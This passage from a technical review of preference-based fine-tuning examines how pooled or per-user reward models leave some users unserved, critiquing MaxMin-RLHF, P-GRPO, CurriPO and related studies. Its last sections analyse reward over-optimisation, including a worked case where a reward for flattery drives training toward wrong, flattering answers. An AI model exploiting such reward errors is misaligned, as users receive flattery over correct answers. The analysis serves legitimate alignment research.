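*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned the argument into an impossibility result for language models trained on a single reward. The pooled model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighting each group $u$ by its share of the data, $\eta(u)$. With two groups, the distance from the fitted preference to group $u$'s own is therefore $1-\eta(u)$ times the distance between the groups. In the 90/10 example, this is 0.9 of the distance between the groups for the minority and 0.1 for the majority.

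They then consider how much a group loses, on its own KL-penalised objective, by getting the pooled policy and not one trained for it. Up to constants that depend on the model, the loss is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{\lambda^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how far the group's preferences stand apart from the others'. (The steps that the paper sketches seem to give the square of $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$, but the bound is positive either way.) More data cannot remove this loss. The theorem applies to any group with distinctive preferences, including the majority, and it compares a shared policy with a tailor-made one. Any single policy must disappoint somebody, but developers can still choose how to divide the disappointment.

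MaxMin-RLHF divides it by maximising the objective of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\; J_u(\pi)$$

where $J_u$ is the usual KL-penalised objective with group $u$'s reward. If nobody knows the groups in advance, the method starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best explains their choices, refits each model to its users, and repeats. Each step of policy training then uses the reward model of the group that is currently doing worst.

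Suppose users get a reward of 1 for their preferred answer and 0 for the other, and ignore the KL penalty. The max-min policy gives A and B equally often, whatever the sizes of the groups. If 90% of users prefer A, average satisfaction is 0.5 under this policy, compared with 0.9 if every user gets A. If a third answer is worth 0.7 to everyone, the max-min policy always gives that answer and the average rises to 0.7, while the pooled reward model would still rank A first. The max-min method is therefore most attractive when a good compromise exists.

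Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups. The win rates below are against the untrained model and come from one of their three pairs of groups.

| Majority to minority | Reward model accuracy, majority | Reward model accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
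| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Most of the drop in the minority's accuracy has already happened when the majority-to-minority ratio reaches 2:1, so a group can lose out without being small. MaxMin did better than the 10:1 model for the minority in all three pairs, by 10 to 15 percentage points. However, its reward models appear to have come from evenly split users, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the minority gained 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points, and the majority also gained slightly. With only 50 test prompts, the smaller gains could easily be chance.

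The researchers blame the minority's poor results after PPO on the inaccurate reward model. The table fits that explanation, but they did not test whether training had also failed to maximise the reward.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the worst-group idea to DPO and the related method IPO. Their method, which they abbreviate to GRPO, is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation. It minimises the largest group loss. After each example, the algorithm raises the weight of that example's group in proportion to the exponential of its loss, so groups that the policy fits badly get larger updates. They also add the user's group to the prompt, so the policy can give groups with opposed preferences different answers instead of a compromise.

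Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, their method improved the worst group's loss and accuracy compared with ordinary IPO, and narrowed the differences between countries. The two worst-served groups already had the lowest accuracy before preference training. If the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation. Ramesh and colleagues point to the base model. They also acknowledge that the method has no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

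### Separating the groups' rewards

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) studied the reward model alone in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons between answers to 20 prompts. A third of the raters preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. The researchers fitted one simple reward model to all the comparisons, then sorted the comparisons into three clusters and fitted a separate model to each.

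| Group, as the paper labels it | Pooled accuracy | Accuracy with separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Minority 1 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Minority 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Separating the groups clearly helped overall, but the experiment can't show that majorities dominate minorities, because all three groups had 20 raters. The supposed majority ended up worst served. The pooled model was less accurate than a coin toss, so it hardly learned anyone's preferences well. The test set contained a quarter of the raters, which leaves roughly 80 comparisons per group, too few for a ten-point difference between groups to be reliable. Gopinadh and colleagues did not train a policy.

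Pooling can also do harm later, when training compares rewards with a baseline. Suppose majority users typically give rewards of about 0.8 and minority users about 0.3, in the same 90/10 proportion, so the shared baseline is the overall average of 0.75. An answer that earns 0.4 from a minority user is better than usual for that user, but it is 0.35 below the baseline, so training makes it less likely. If the baseline were the minority's own average, training would make the answer more likely.

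Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, offer this remedy. Their method, P-GRPO, sorts users into clusters and keeps a running mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of all the rewards that each cluster $p$ has received. An output with reward $R$ then gets an advantage of

$$\frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

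where ordinary GRPO would use the mean and standard deviation of the outputs sampled together. They argue that GRPO's normalisation favours the commonest preferences.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because in their set-up each group of sampled outputs is for a single user and prompt, so ordinary GRPO never compares one user's rewards with another's. Their numerical example has three clusters whose outputs succeed 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. Under GRPO, the average size of the advantage is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, and they say that P-GRPO corrects this imbalance. But a cluster that succeeds with probability $\rho$ has $\mu_p = \rho$ and $\sigma_p = \sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, and with these values P-GRPO's formula gives the same three averages.

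P-GRPO does differ from GRPO when all the rewards in a group tie. If all eight outputs fail for a cluster that succeeds 10% of the time, GRPO learns nothing from them, while P-GRPO gives each an advantage of −0.33. If all eight succeed, P-GRPO gives each +3. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using data that GRPO discards.

The main test was to predict which of four films a user watched next. The prompts described each user's age, gender, occupation and viewing history, and the reward depended mainly on whether the prediction was right. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

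| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| One running average for all users | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| P-GRPO, ten clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| P-GRPO, random cluster labels | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

Separate baselines raised accuracy by 2.7 points over the second row, which is the best comparison for the claim about mixing users. The gain disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random, so the clusters carried useful information. But the gap between clusters was no smaller than with the shared average. The experiment supports using separate baselines to improve average accuracy, but gives little sign that they especially help the worst-off users.

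Wang and colleagues also trained models to write book reviews and music descriptions. A language model judge preferred P-GRPO's outputs to GRPO's in every cluster. P-GRPO's overall win rate across two judges and three versions of the judging prompt was 67% to 75% for book reviews, but only 50% to 56% for music. The book clusters were star ratings, so they separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones rather than different kinds of reader.

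### A reward model for each user

If pooling is the problem, the obvious remedy is to score each answer according to the person who asked. That requires reward models that can tell what a particular person wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met the list and another that avoided it. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, though slightly lower ones to those that avoided the list. On the user's own criteria, they gave the answers that met the list about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

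The best general model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, using only general judgement and no information about the user. When Ma and colleagues gave it the user's list of criteria, accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. The model can easily check an answer against known criteria, so the difficulty is working out what the user wants.

Reward models built for personalisation did no better. Five methods based on an 8-billion-parameter language model scored between 49% and 68%. Adding a description of the user improved most of these results, but none exceeded 71%. A plain Bradley–Terry model based on a 3-billion-parameter model scored 71% on lifestyle questions without the description and 69% with it. The test was hard because the methods had learned from a different data set and had only one question per user. A reward model fitted to many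 comparisons from the same person could do much better.

Ma and colleagues also examined whether benchmark scores predict the results of training. They took six general reward models, again without user information, and used each for best-of-16 selection and for PPO with a policy of half a billion parameters. A larger language model graded the answers against the users' criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these grades was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two older personalised benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. With only six reward models, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation for best-of-16 may also be low because 16 answers from one small policy differ much less in how well they suit the user than the benchmark's pairs do.

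The least accurate of the six reward models, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best PPO policy, which scored 0.33 against about 0.14 for the untrained model. The more accurate InternLM2-20B produced a policy that scored only 0.08, so training with it made the policy worse. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so over-optimisation is a plausible cause, but the paper doesn't report the proxy rewards that would confirm it.

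The personalised reward models were too inaccurate to test the pooling explanation fairly, so these results don't refute it. If the explanation is right, the gap between users should disappear once every user has an accurate reward model and a policy trained on it. In the 90/10 example, a reward model fitted only to the minority's labels ranks B first, and a policy trained on it should learn to give B as reliably as the majority's policy gives A. Simulated robots allow a better test because a formula can define what each user wants. Kim and Choi argue from such experiments that accurate reward models for every user are not enough to close the gap.

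## The case that accurate individual reward models can still leave users unserved

Kim and Choi fitted a separate reward model to each simulated user's comparisons and trained it until it ordered at least 90% of held-out pairs correctly. No user's labels influenced another user's reward model, so pooling users' labels can't explain a poor result. They then trained a separate policy for each user with PPO, and some of these policies hardly satisfied their users. Kim and Choi attribute this to the policy training, arguing that some accurate reward models are much harder to optimise than others when training starts from an untrained policy. Their remedy, CurriPO, uses policies trained for easily served users as starting policies for the rest.

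### Scripted users with a target

The experiments use two standard robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, a single hopping leg. The users are short programs, in populations of 12 or 100, and each has a target. In two of the four tasks, the target is a speed. In the other two, the target also includes energy use for HalfCheetah and height for Hopper. Kim and Choi left out target combinations that their data collection rarely produced, such as high speed with low energy use.

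A user's satisfaction at one moment depends on how far the robot's behaviour $d$ is from the target $c_u$:

$$g_u(d) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|(d-c_u)/\eta_u\|^2}{b_u}\right)$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the user's tolerance in each dimension and $b_u$ sets the width of the curve. With $b_u = 1$, a robot scores 0.37 if it misses its target by one tolerance, 0.02 if it misses by two, and 0.0001 if it misses by three. The user's overall satisfaction is the average score over ten fresh runs of a policy, and it serves as the true reward.

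To collect movements for the users to compare, Kim and Choi trained ten policies per task with hand-written rewards for various target speeds. They recorded each policy at nine points in its training, cut the recordings into 25-step stretches and added some random movement. They drew all the pairs from this pool, and a program labelled each one according to which stretch had the higher total satisfaction.

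Half of the experiments used noisy labels. The program gave more weight to the end of each stretch, treated near-ties as ties, and discarded pairs in which both stretches were very poor. It made the remaining choices partly at random and then reversed a tenth of them. The reward models still had to agree with the noise-free labels on 90% of held-out pairs. The noisy experiments therefore test whether the results hold for reward models of a different shape, but not whether they hold for inaccurate ones.

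### Who goes unserved

Ordinary per-user training ran for 1.2 million simulation steps per user. With 100 users and noise-free labels, mean satisfaction was 0.35 for HalfCheetah users and 0.31 for Hopper users when they had only a target speed. It fell to 0.23 when HalfCheetah users also had an energy target, and to 0.14 when Hopper users also had a height target. The least satisfied user in each task scored between 0.001 and 0.018. Satisfaction fell as the target speed rose.

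The means are hard to judge because we don't know the highest value a policy could reach. The robot needs time to get up to speed and the policies act partly at random, so even an excellent policy would score below 1. Training some policies directly on the satisfaction formula would have given a benchmark, but Kim and Choi do not report doing this. The scores near zero are easier to interpret, because CurriPO later satisfied some of the same users far better with the same reward models.

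The satisfaction formula may be one reason high speeds are hard to reach. Suppose a user wants speed 5, with a tolerance of 0.5 and $b_u = 1$. If a policy's speed varies between 3.7 and 4.3, satisfaction rises from 0.001 at the slow end to 0.14 at the fast end, which gives training a clear reason to reinforce the faster movements. If its speed varies between 0.7 and 1.3, satisfaction is below $10^{-23}$ at both ends, so the objective is effectively flat.

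The learned reward may not be as flat as the formula. A noise-free label records which of two stretches is better, however small the difference, so a reward model could learn to score speed 1.3 well above speed 0.7. The noisy labels are less useful for this, because the program discarded a pair if neither stretch reached a tenth of the user's average. With 100 users, noise lowered mean satisfaction under ordinary training in three of the four tasks and raised it in the fourth, which is weak evidence that this matters.

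### Other users' rewards as a curriculum

A curriculum, in machine learning, is a sequence of training tasks that runs from easy to hard. Engineers usually design the tasks or write a program to generate them. CurriPO uses the reward models of the other users instead. It saves every policy it trains, beginning with the untrained one, and repeats five steps:

1. Run each saved policy for six episodes of 1,000 steps and score its movements with every user's reward model.
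2. Convert the scores into percentiles of the pool. A policy's competence for a user is the average percentile of its movements under that user's reward model, so a competence of 0.8 means that they outscore 80% of the pool on average.
3. Find each user's population coverage, which is the highest competence that any saved policy has for that user.
4. Set aside users whose coverage is below 0.6, and choose the one with the lowest coverage from those who remain.
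5. Take the saved policy with the highest competence for the chosen user, train it on that user's reward for 400,000 steps, and save the result.

Percentiles are necessary because the raw scores of two reward models have no common scale. Step 5 includes a KL penalty relative to the warm-start policy, with a coefficient of 0.01. Training can return to a reward model up to twice if a newer policy offers a better start than the one used before. The process stops when every user's coverage reaches 0.9 or after 9.6 million training steps. Each user then receives the saved policy with the highest competence under their reward model.

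Suppose there are three users, who want speeds of 1, 3 and 5, and two saved policies: the untrained one and one trained for the first user. These competences are invented:

| | User who wants 1 | User who wants 3 | User who wants 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Policy trained for speed 1 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Population coverage | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The user who wants speed 5 has the lowest coverage, but CurriPO postpones that user because the coverage is under 0.6. Of the other two, the user who wants speed 3 has the lower coverage, so CurriPO trains on that user's reward, starting from the policy for speed 1. If the new policy has a competence of 0.91 for its own user and 0.74 for the user who wants speed 5, the latter passes the threshold, and CurriPO trains for that user next, starting from the new policy. Once another policy reaches 0.9 for that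 user, the process ends and each user gets a different policy.

In this example the policies form a single chain. They form a tree when the best starting policy for a user is an earlier one, which is common when users differ in two ways. A policy for fast, low hopping may be a poor start for a user who wants slow, high hopping, so CurriPO can branch from an earlier policy instead.

A weakness of competence is that it measures a policy's rank within the pool rather than the user's satisfaction. If only 5% of the pool comes near speed 5, a much slower policy could still reach a competence of 0.9 for the user who wants that speed.

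### Gains in the mean and for the worst-served users

The table gives results for 100 users with noise-free labels. Nash satisfaction is the geometric mean of all users' satisfaction, which falls sharply when any user's satisfaction is near zero. If two users are both at 0.5, the arithmetic mean and the Nash satisfaction are both 0.5. If one is at 0.98 and the other at 0.02, the arithmetic mean is still 0.5 but the Nash satisfaction is 0.14.

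| Task | Mean, ordinary training | Mean, CurriPO | Nash, ordinary training | Nash, CurriPO | Worst user, ordinary training | Worst user, CurriPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed | 0.352 | 0.512 | 0.196 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.235 |
| HalfCheetah, speed and energy | 0.227 | 0.319 | 0.162 | 0.311 | 0.018 | 0.155 |
| Hopper, speed | 0.309 | 0.415 | 0.186 | 0.346 | 0.008 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, speed and height | 0.142 | 0.280 | 0.102 | 0.241 | 0.011 | 0.077 |

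The Nash and worst-user figures improve by a larger factor than the mean, so the gains went largely to users whom ordinary training had failed. In both HalfCheetah tasks, CurriPO's Nash satisfaction is almost as high as its mean, which implies that its users were about equally satisfied. Satisfaction varied more among Hopper users and was still very low for the worst-served.

Kim and Choi also compared CurriPO with four other methods. One adds an exploration bonus to ordinary training. Another, VPL, fits one reward model to all users and adjusts it to each user with a few of their labelled pairs. CPL and IPL learn policies from the comparisons without a separate reward model. CurriPO had the highest mean satisfaction in all 16 combinations of the four tasks, two population sizes and two kinds of label, at 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative.

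Each result comes from three random seeds. Kim and Choi report a significance test over eight settings with $p = 0.0078$. CurriPO won in all eight, which gives the lowest p-value this test can produce with eight pairs. The settings reuse the same robots and kinds of target, so they aren't eight independent pieces of evidence. The result is still impressively consistent for such a small study.

CurriPO lost one of the 16 comparisons of worst-served users. With 12 Hopper users who had speed and height targets and gave noise-free labels, its worst-served user got 0.037, against 0.062 with IPL. In the HalfCheetah speed task with 100 users, IPL's worst-served user got 0.075, against 0.001 with ordinary PPO training. IPL learns only from the pool and never tries new behaviour in the simulator, so the pool seems to have contained behaviour closer to that user's target than anything PPO found for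 its own worst-served user.

For 100 users, CurriPO took 1.6 hours and the other methods took 22 to 48. Ordinary training needed 120 million simulation steps, while CurriPO could use at most 9.6 million, enough for 24 stages. So at most 24 trained policies, plus the untrained one, served all 100 users. CurriPO's time advantage would shrink on a large cluster, because per-user runs can all run at the same time while CurriPO's stages have to run in sequence.

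Kim and Choi argue that a curriculum emerges when the population is diverse enough. Their results suggest that a dozen users can be enough for tasks this simple. With noise-free labels, increasing the number of users from 12 to 100 barely changed mean satisfaction for HalfCheetah. Mean satisfaction rose from 0.355 to 0.415 for Hopper users with speed targets, and fell from 0.328 to 0.280 for Hopper users with speed and height targets.

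### Ruling out simpler explanations

In the HalfCheetah speed task with 12 users, Kim and Choi found that more training did not steadily improve satisfaction at the target speeds that ordinary training had served worst. They tried budgets from 0.4 to 3.2 million steps per user. Satisfaction stayed at 0.001 for a target speed of 5, and went up and down for a target speed of 3.75. The largest budget equals eight CurriPO stages, so it's unlikely that CurriPO did better only because its final policy had inherited more training.

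Poor exploration was another possible cause. Random network distillation gives a policy a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network with random weights, and the bonus is its prediction error, which is larger in states it has rarely seen. With 12 HalfCheetah users and noise-free labels, this raised mean satisfaction in the speed task from 0.341 to 0.388. With 100 users, it changed the mean by less than 0.01 in all four tasks. Kim and Choi report only one bonus strength, so a better-tuned bonus might help more. The bonus also doesn't favour fast running over other unfamiliar movements, such as new ways of falling.

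CurriPO also benefits from letting its users choose among all the saved policies. Kim and Choi therefore applied the same rule to the other methods, giving each user the policy that scored highest under their own reward model, even if it was trained for someone else. For ordinary training with 100 users and noise-free labels, this raised mean satisfaction by between 0.006 and 0.027, while CurriPO's lead was between 0.09 and 0.16. The choice does little for a user who wants speed 5, for example, if none of the 100 policies runs that fast.

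The order of training also mattered. CurriPO had reached each hard target by training on a sequence of other users' rewards first. Kim and Choi shuffled that sequence but kept the number of stages, the budget for each stage and the KL penalty the same.

| Target speed | Shuffled order | CurriPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.613 |
| 3.75 | 0.212 | 0.559 |
| 4.5 | 0.159 | 0.433 |
| 4.75 | 0.147 | 0.441 |
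| 5 | 0.128 | 0.445 |

At speed 5, even the shuffled sequence did much better than the 0.001 from ordinary training, and the right order more than tripled the shuffled result. Warm starts from other users' policies therefore helped even out of order. All three policies for that user trained on the same reward model, so this is the paper's best evidence that the starting policy was the obstacle.

Removing parts of the method gave more mixed results. A version that always continued from the latest policy, in a single chain, did much worse. For 100 Hopper users with noise-free labels and speed targets, it reached 0.081, compared with 0.309 for ordinary training, so a badly organised curriculum can be worse than none. Forbidding the reuse of reward models made little difference in most settings. Removing the KL penalty usually lowered satisfaction and made it vary more between seeds, but raised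 the mean in two of the 16 combinations.

The 0.6 threshold was essential. When Kim and Choi removed it, CurriPO always trained for the least-covered user, however poor the available start. Mean satisfaction across eight settings with 100 users fell from 0.365 to 0.208, and with noise-free labels it was lower than under ordinary training in every task. Kim and Choi conclude that the threshold needs no careful tuning, because the average stayed between 0.356 and 0.365 for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. This is true of the average, but individual tasks varied a lot. For HalfCheetah users with speed and energy targets and noise-free labels, satisfaction was 0.327 with a threshold of 0.55 but only 0.174 with 0.5, which is below the 0.227 that ordinary training achieved.

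### Stalled, misled or just slow?

A satisfaction of 0.001 at speed 5 could come from a policy that never started moving, or from one that got a good part of the way there, because with a small tolerance the satisfaction formula is almost as flat at speed 3 as at a standstill. It could also come from over-optimisation, if PPO found movements that the reward model scored highly but the user would have strongly disliked. The learned reward during training would help distinguish these cases, but Kim and Choi show only true satisfaction.

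They describe the failures as local optima and support this with case studies. For some users, training on the learned reward starting from an early policy lowered true satisfaction, while training on the same reward starting from a later policy made for another user raised it substantially. The drop in satisfaction fits over-optimisation at least as well as it fits a local optimum.

The 90% accuracy requirement applies only to pairs from the pool. PPO can produce movements unlike any in it, so the reward model could still have errors that PPO exploits. CurriPO reached 0.445 with the same reward model, which shows that the model was accurate enough to guide a policy that started nearby, but not that it was accurate for every movement an untrained policy might find. Scoring the failed policy and CurriPO's policy with that user's reward model would help to show whether the optimisation or the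 reward model failed. If the failed policy scored higher, PPO had succeeded in maximising the reward and the reward was wrong.

This problem may appear in CurriPO's results. Kim and Choi say that runs rarely reached the limit of 9.6 million steps, so most must have stopped because coverage had reached at least 0.9 for every user. Yet in the noise-free tasks, the worst-served of 100 Hopper users had a true satisfaction of only 0.055 or 0.077. Either the percentile was too easy a test, as it would be with a pool containing few fast movements, or the reward models overrated the policies those users received.

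Running at speed 5 may simply be difficult for PPO whatever the reward. HalfCheetah's standard reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so it encourages the agent to run ever faster. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports that PPO trained on this reward averaged about 4,068 per episode after one million steps. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the average speed was a little over 4. If Kim and Choi use the same units, speed 5 was near the limit of what PPO could be expected to reach in their 1.2 million steps.

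The limit also depends on the code. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists returns between 1,669 and 5,819 for four implementations of PPO after one million steps, which correspond to speeds of roughly 2 to 6, though the versions of the robot differed somewhat. The guide's own implementation earned 4,332 after one million steps and 6,414 after eight million. A good implementation trained for 3.2 million steps on the standard reward would probably come close to speed 5. The failure of the longest runs therefore suggests that the reward was part of the problem.

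The pool could provide a better answer, since PPO trained most of its policies on hand-written speed rewards for 600,000 steps each. If some of those policies ran at about speed 5, then PPO can reach that speed in half the usual number of steps with a suitable reward, and the shape of the learned reward is the problem. If none of them did, the pool contained few or no examples near the target, and 90% accuracy on the pool was weak evidence that the reward model was accurate for the user who wanted to go that fast. Kim and Choi's explanation is convincing in the first case and much less so in the second.

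### Stepping stones

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) is a precedent for CurriPO's central idea, that the way to reach a hard goal may be to pursue someone else's goal first. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. It keeps a collection of courses, each with its own walker, and creates new courses by randomly altering old ones. From time to time it tests walkers on other courses, and if one does better than a course's current walker, it takes that walker's place.

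Direct training failed on the courses that POET had created and solved. On three courses with wide gaps, rough ground or high stumps, the best of five runs scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, where success required 230. The walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle, because they lost 100 points if they fell. They were stuck in a local optimum, and this diagnosis is firmer than Kim and Choi's because the researchers could see the problem in the walkers' behaviour.

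POET's other comparisons also resemble CurriPO's later ones. With the same computing budget, a single path of gradually harder courses often worked for the easiest group of targets but not for the two harder groups. When the researchers switched off transfers between courses, POET solved none of the hardest kind. POET accepted a new course only if existing walkers scored between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes hopeless cases much as CurriPO's threshold of 0.6 does.

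In an example from POET, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle in a crouch, and 3,000 further rounds of training there brought no real change. A copy trained on a course with small stumps eventually learned to stand up and jump. After POET moved that copy back to flat ground and trained it further, it scored 349, while the crouching walker had reached only 309 with the same amount of training. CurriPO allows reward models to return to training because a detour like this can help.

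POET invents its own tasks, so it can fill in a missing step, and the researchers chose the test courses from those it had already solved. CurriPO has to serve particular users and relies on other users to provide the intermediate steps. If everyone wanted either speed 1 or speed 5, the users who wanted speed 5 might never pass the threshold. A person with very unusual wishes could therefore remain unserved because no other users have similar ones, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. A developer could fix this by adding invented users with intermediate targets, at least where the targets are as simple as a speed. POET also learned nothing from human preferences and trained its walkers with an evolutionary method, so it supports the idea of stepping stones but provides little evidence about learned rewards.

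Other work on simulated robots supports the importance of warm starts. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), robots trained first on part of the reward and then on the full reward, including its constraints. Robots that trained on the full reward throughout sometimes satisfied the constraints but never learned the task. The researchers separately erased the trained network weights and the stored experience between phases, and found that the weights accounted for most of the benefit. *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) gives a theoretical analysis of task sequences in which each task is close enough to the one before that the best policy for one is a nearly optimal start for the next. From such a start, policy gradient needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

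### Would the same happen with language models?

Kim and Choi did not test language models, and their policies are much smaller, with layers only 64 units wide. Robot speed is also an unusually convenient preference because speeds lie on a line, so it is easy to see which preference is a stepping stone to another. A preference for dry humour has no obvious place between two others. CurriPO needs only the reward models to find an order, but whether a useful order exists for such preferences is an open question.

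The assumption of 90% accuracy is also hard to meet for language models. No model in Ma and colleagues' benchmark exceeded 76% accuracy without the user's list of criteria. Training a separate model to infer the criteria from a user's earlier questions often improved results, but accuracy remained well below the near-perfect level reached with the true criteria. Pasting the earlier questions into the prompt reduced accuracy. For now, if a user is unhappy with a personalised language model, its reward model is probably inaccurate, though there may be other problems too.

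Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence from language models in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They consider reinforcement learning for each user impractical, so they studied reward-guided decoding, which leaves the policy unchanged. At each step of an answer, this method takes the most likely next tokens, adds a multiple of the personal reward model's score to each token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. They measured how often the combined score ranked a user's preferred answer above the rejected one.

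On a set of summaries with simple differences in style, a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to the accuracy of the combined score. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's $\tau$) was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. One personalised method had a reward accuracy of 77%, but its combined score ranked only 50% to 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% to 65% for the language model alone. Another method, LoRE, had a reward accuracy of 83%, and its combined score ranked 81% of pairs correctly. In a further test, models wrote titles for researchers' abstracts, and the researchers compared them with the authors' own titles. Methods whose reward accuracy differed by 20 points produced titles of almost the same quality.

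This agrees with Kim and Choi that an accurate personal reward model may not lead to a satisfied user, but the cause is probably different, because reward-guided decoding involves no training run that could stall. It does require scores for unfinished answers, and most reward models learn from finished ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Rezk and colleagues got better titles by putting relevant examples of the user's past preferences in the prompt, which needs no reward model.

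## Whether a reward that is easier to maximise is also easier to exploit

Kim and Choi treat a reward that is hard to maximise as a problem, because the model then fails to serve the user whose preferences the reward represents. But this difficulty could also protect people. Every learned reward misjudges some outputs, and a policy that training barely changes may never produce them. In the over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues, the true reward rises and then falls as optimisation continues, so a slow enough run would end while the true reward was still rising.

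A reward model that gives the policy's outputs clearly different scores trains the policy quickly, whether or not the scores are right. Training against RM-Gemma-2B, for example, raised that model's own score the most, but not the true reward. People who worry about exploitation conclude that large score differences are dangerous. Others think the danger comes from errors in the scores, and that a reward that barely differs between outputs merely wastes the training budget.

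### Speed and direction

Doubling every score doubles the gaps between outputs' scores without changing their order. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, training then follows the same path at twice the speed. It reaches the best policy on that path in half the time, and if training continues, the decline also comes in half the time. A developer who can tell when to stop therefore gets an equally good policy. With a fixed number of steps, though, doubling the scores can turn an undertrained policy into an over-optimised one. With a KL penalty, doubling the scores gives the same optimum as halving $\lambda$.

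Real reward models also differ in what their scores respond to. For a tabular policy trained on a proxy, the true reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r^*(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,A(y)\,A^*(y)$$

where $A(y)$ is the output's proxy reward minus the policy's average proxy reward, and $A^*(y)$ is the same difference for the true reward. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give four answers: right or wrong, and flattering or plain. The true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a reward model adds 2 points for flattery, its reward variance is 1.25, compared with 0.25 for the true reward, and its own score at first rises five times as fast. The true reward initially rises at the same speed under both. If the policy has no answer that is both right and flattering, training ends with the wrong, flattering one.

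High variance makes a reward easier to exploit when the extra variance comes from errors in the reward, but it helps the policy improve faster when it comes from real differences in quality.

### Which errors matter to policy gradient

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* classifies reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises. The analysis assumes a single prompt with a finite set of outputs, exact gradients, infinitely small steps and no KL penalty. The policy's probabilities are a softmax of weighted sums of each output's features. If the feature vectors of different outputs are orthogonal and of equal length, the policy is equivalent to a tabular one.

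| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can end on the bad output |
| A bad output that starts out likelier than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall there |
| An output gets a wrong score that is still below the policy's starting average | Benign |
| An output that the policy hardly ever gives gets a wrong score | Benign |
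| A mediocre output that starts out likelier than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial: training avoids stalling there |

The error in the third row is benign because the policy's average proxy reward never falls during this kind of training. An output that starts below the average stays below it, so its own contribution always pushes its probability parameter down. The exceptions are when the output shares features with high-scoring ones and can rise with them, and when it is the best output, so pushing it down is harmful.

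The fourth row should be read with more caution. The researchers proved that a policy trained on the true reward and one trained on a proxy that is wrong only about rare outputs stay close up to time $T$ if those outputs are rare enough. With feature vectors of length 1 and an error of 1 point, keeping the two policies within 5 percentage points of each other requires the rare outputs to have a combined starting probability below about 5 in a million for $T=1$ and 2 in 10 billion for $T=2$, so the guarantee is only useful for short training. Lukas's argument about very rare errors concerns the optimum, so the same error can be harmless early in training and disastrous later.

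### How a mediocre output stalls training

The last row of the table is surprising. The researchers simulated this case with a true reward of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. The starting probabilities below are invented, and the growth rates are per unit of training time.

| | Best | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
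| Initial growth in probability, training on the true reward | −11% | +3% | −26% |
| Proxy reward with one error | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Initial growth in probability, training on the proxy | +3.6% | −0.2% | +1.4% |

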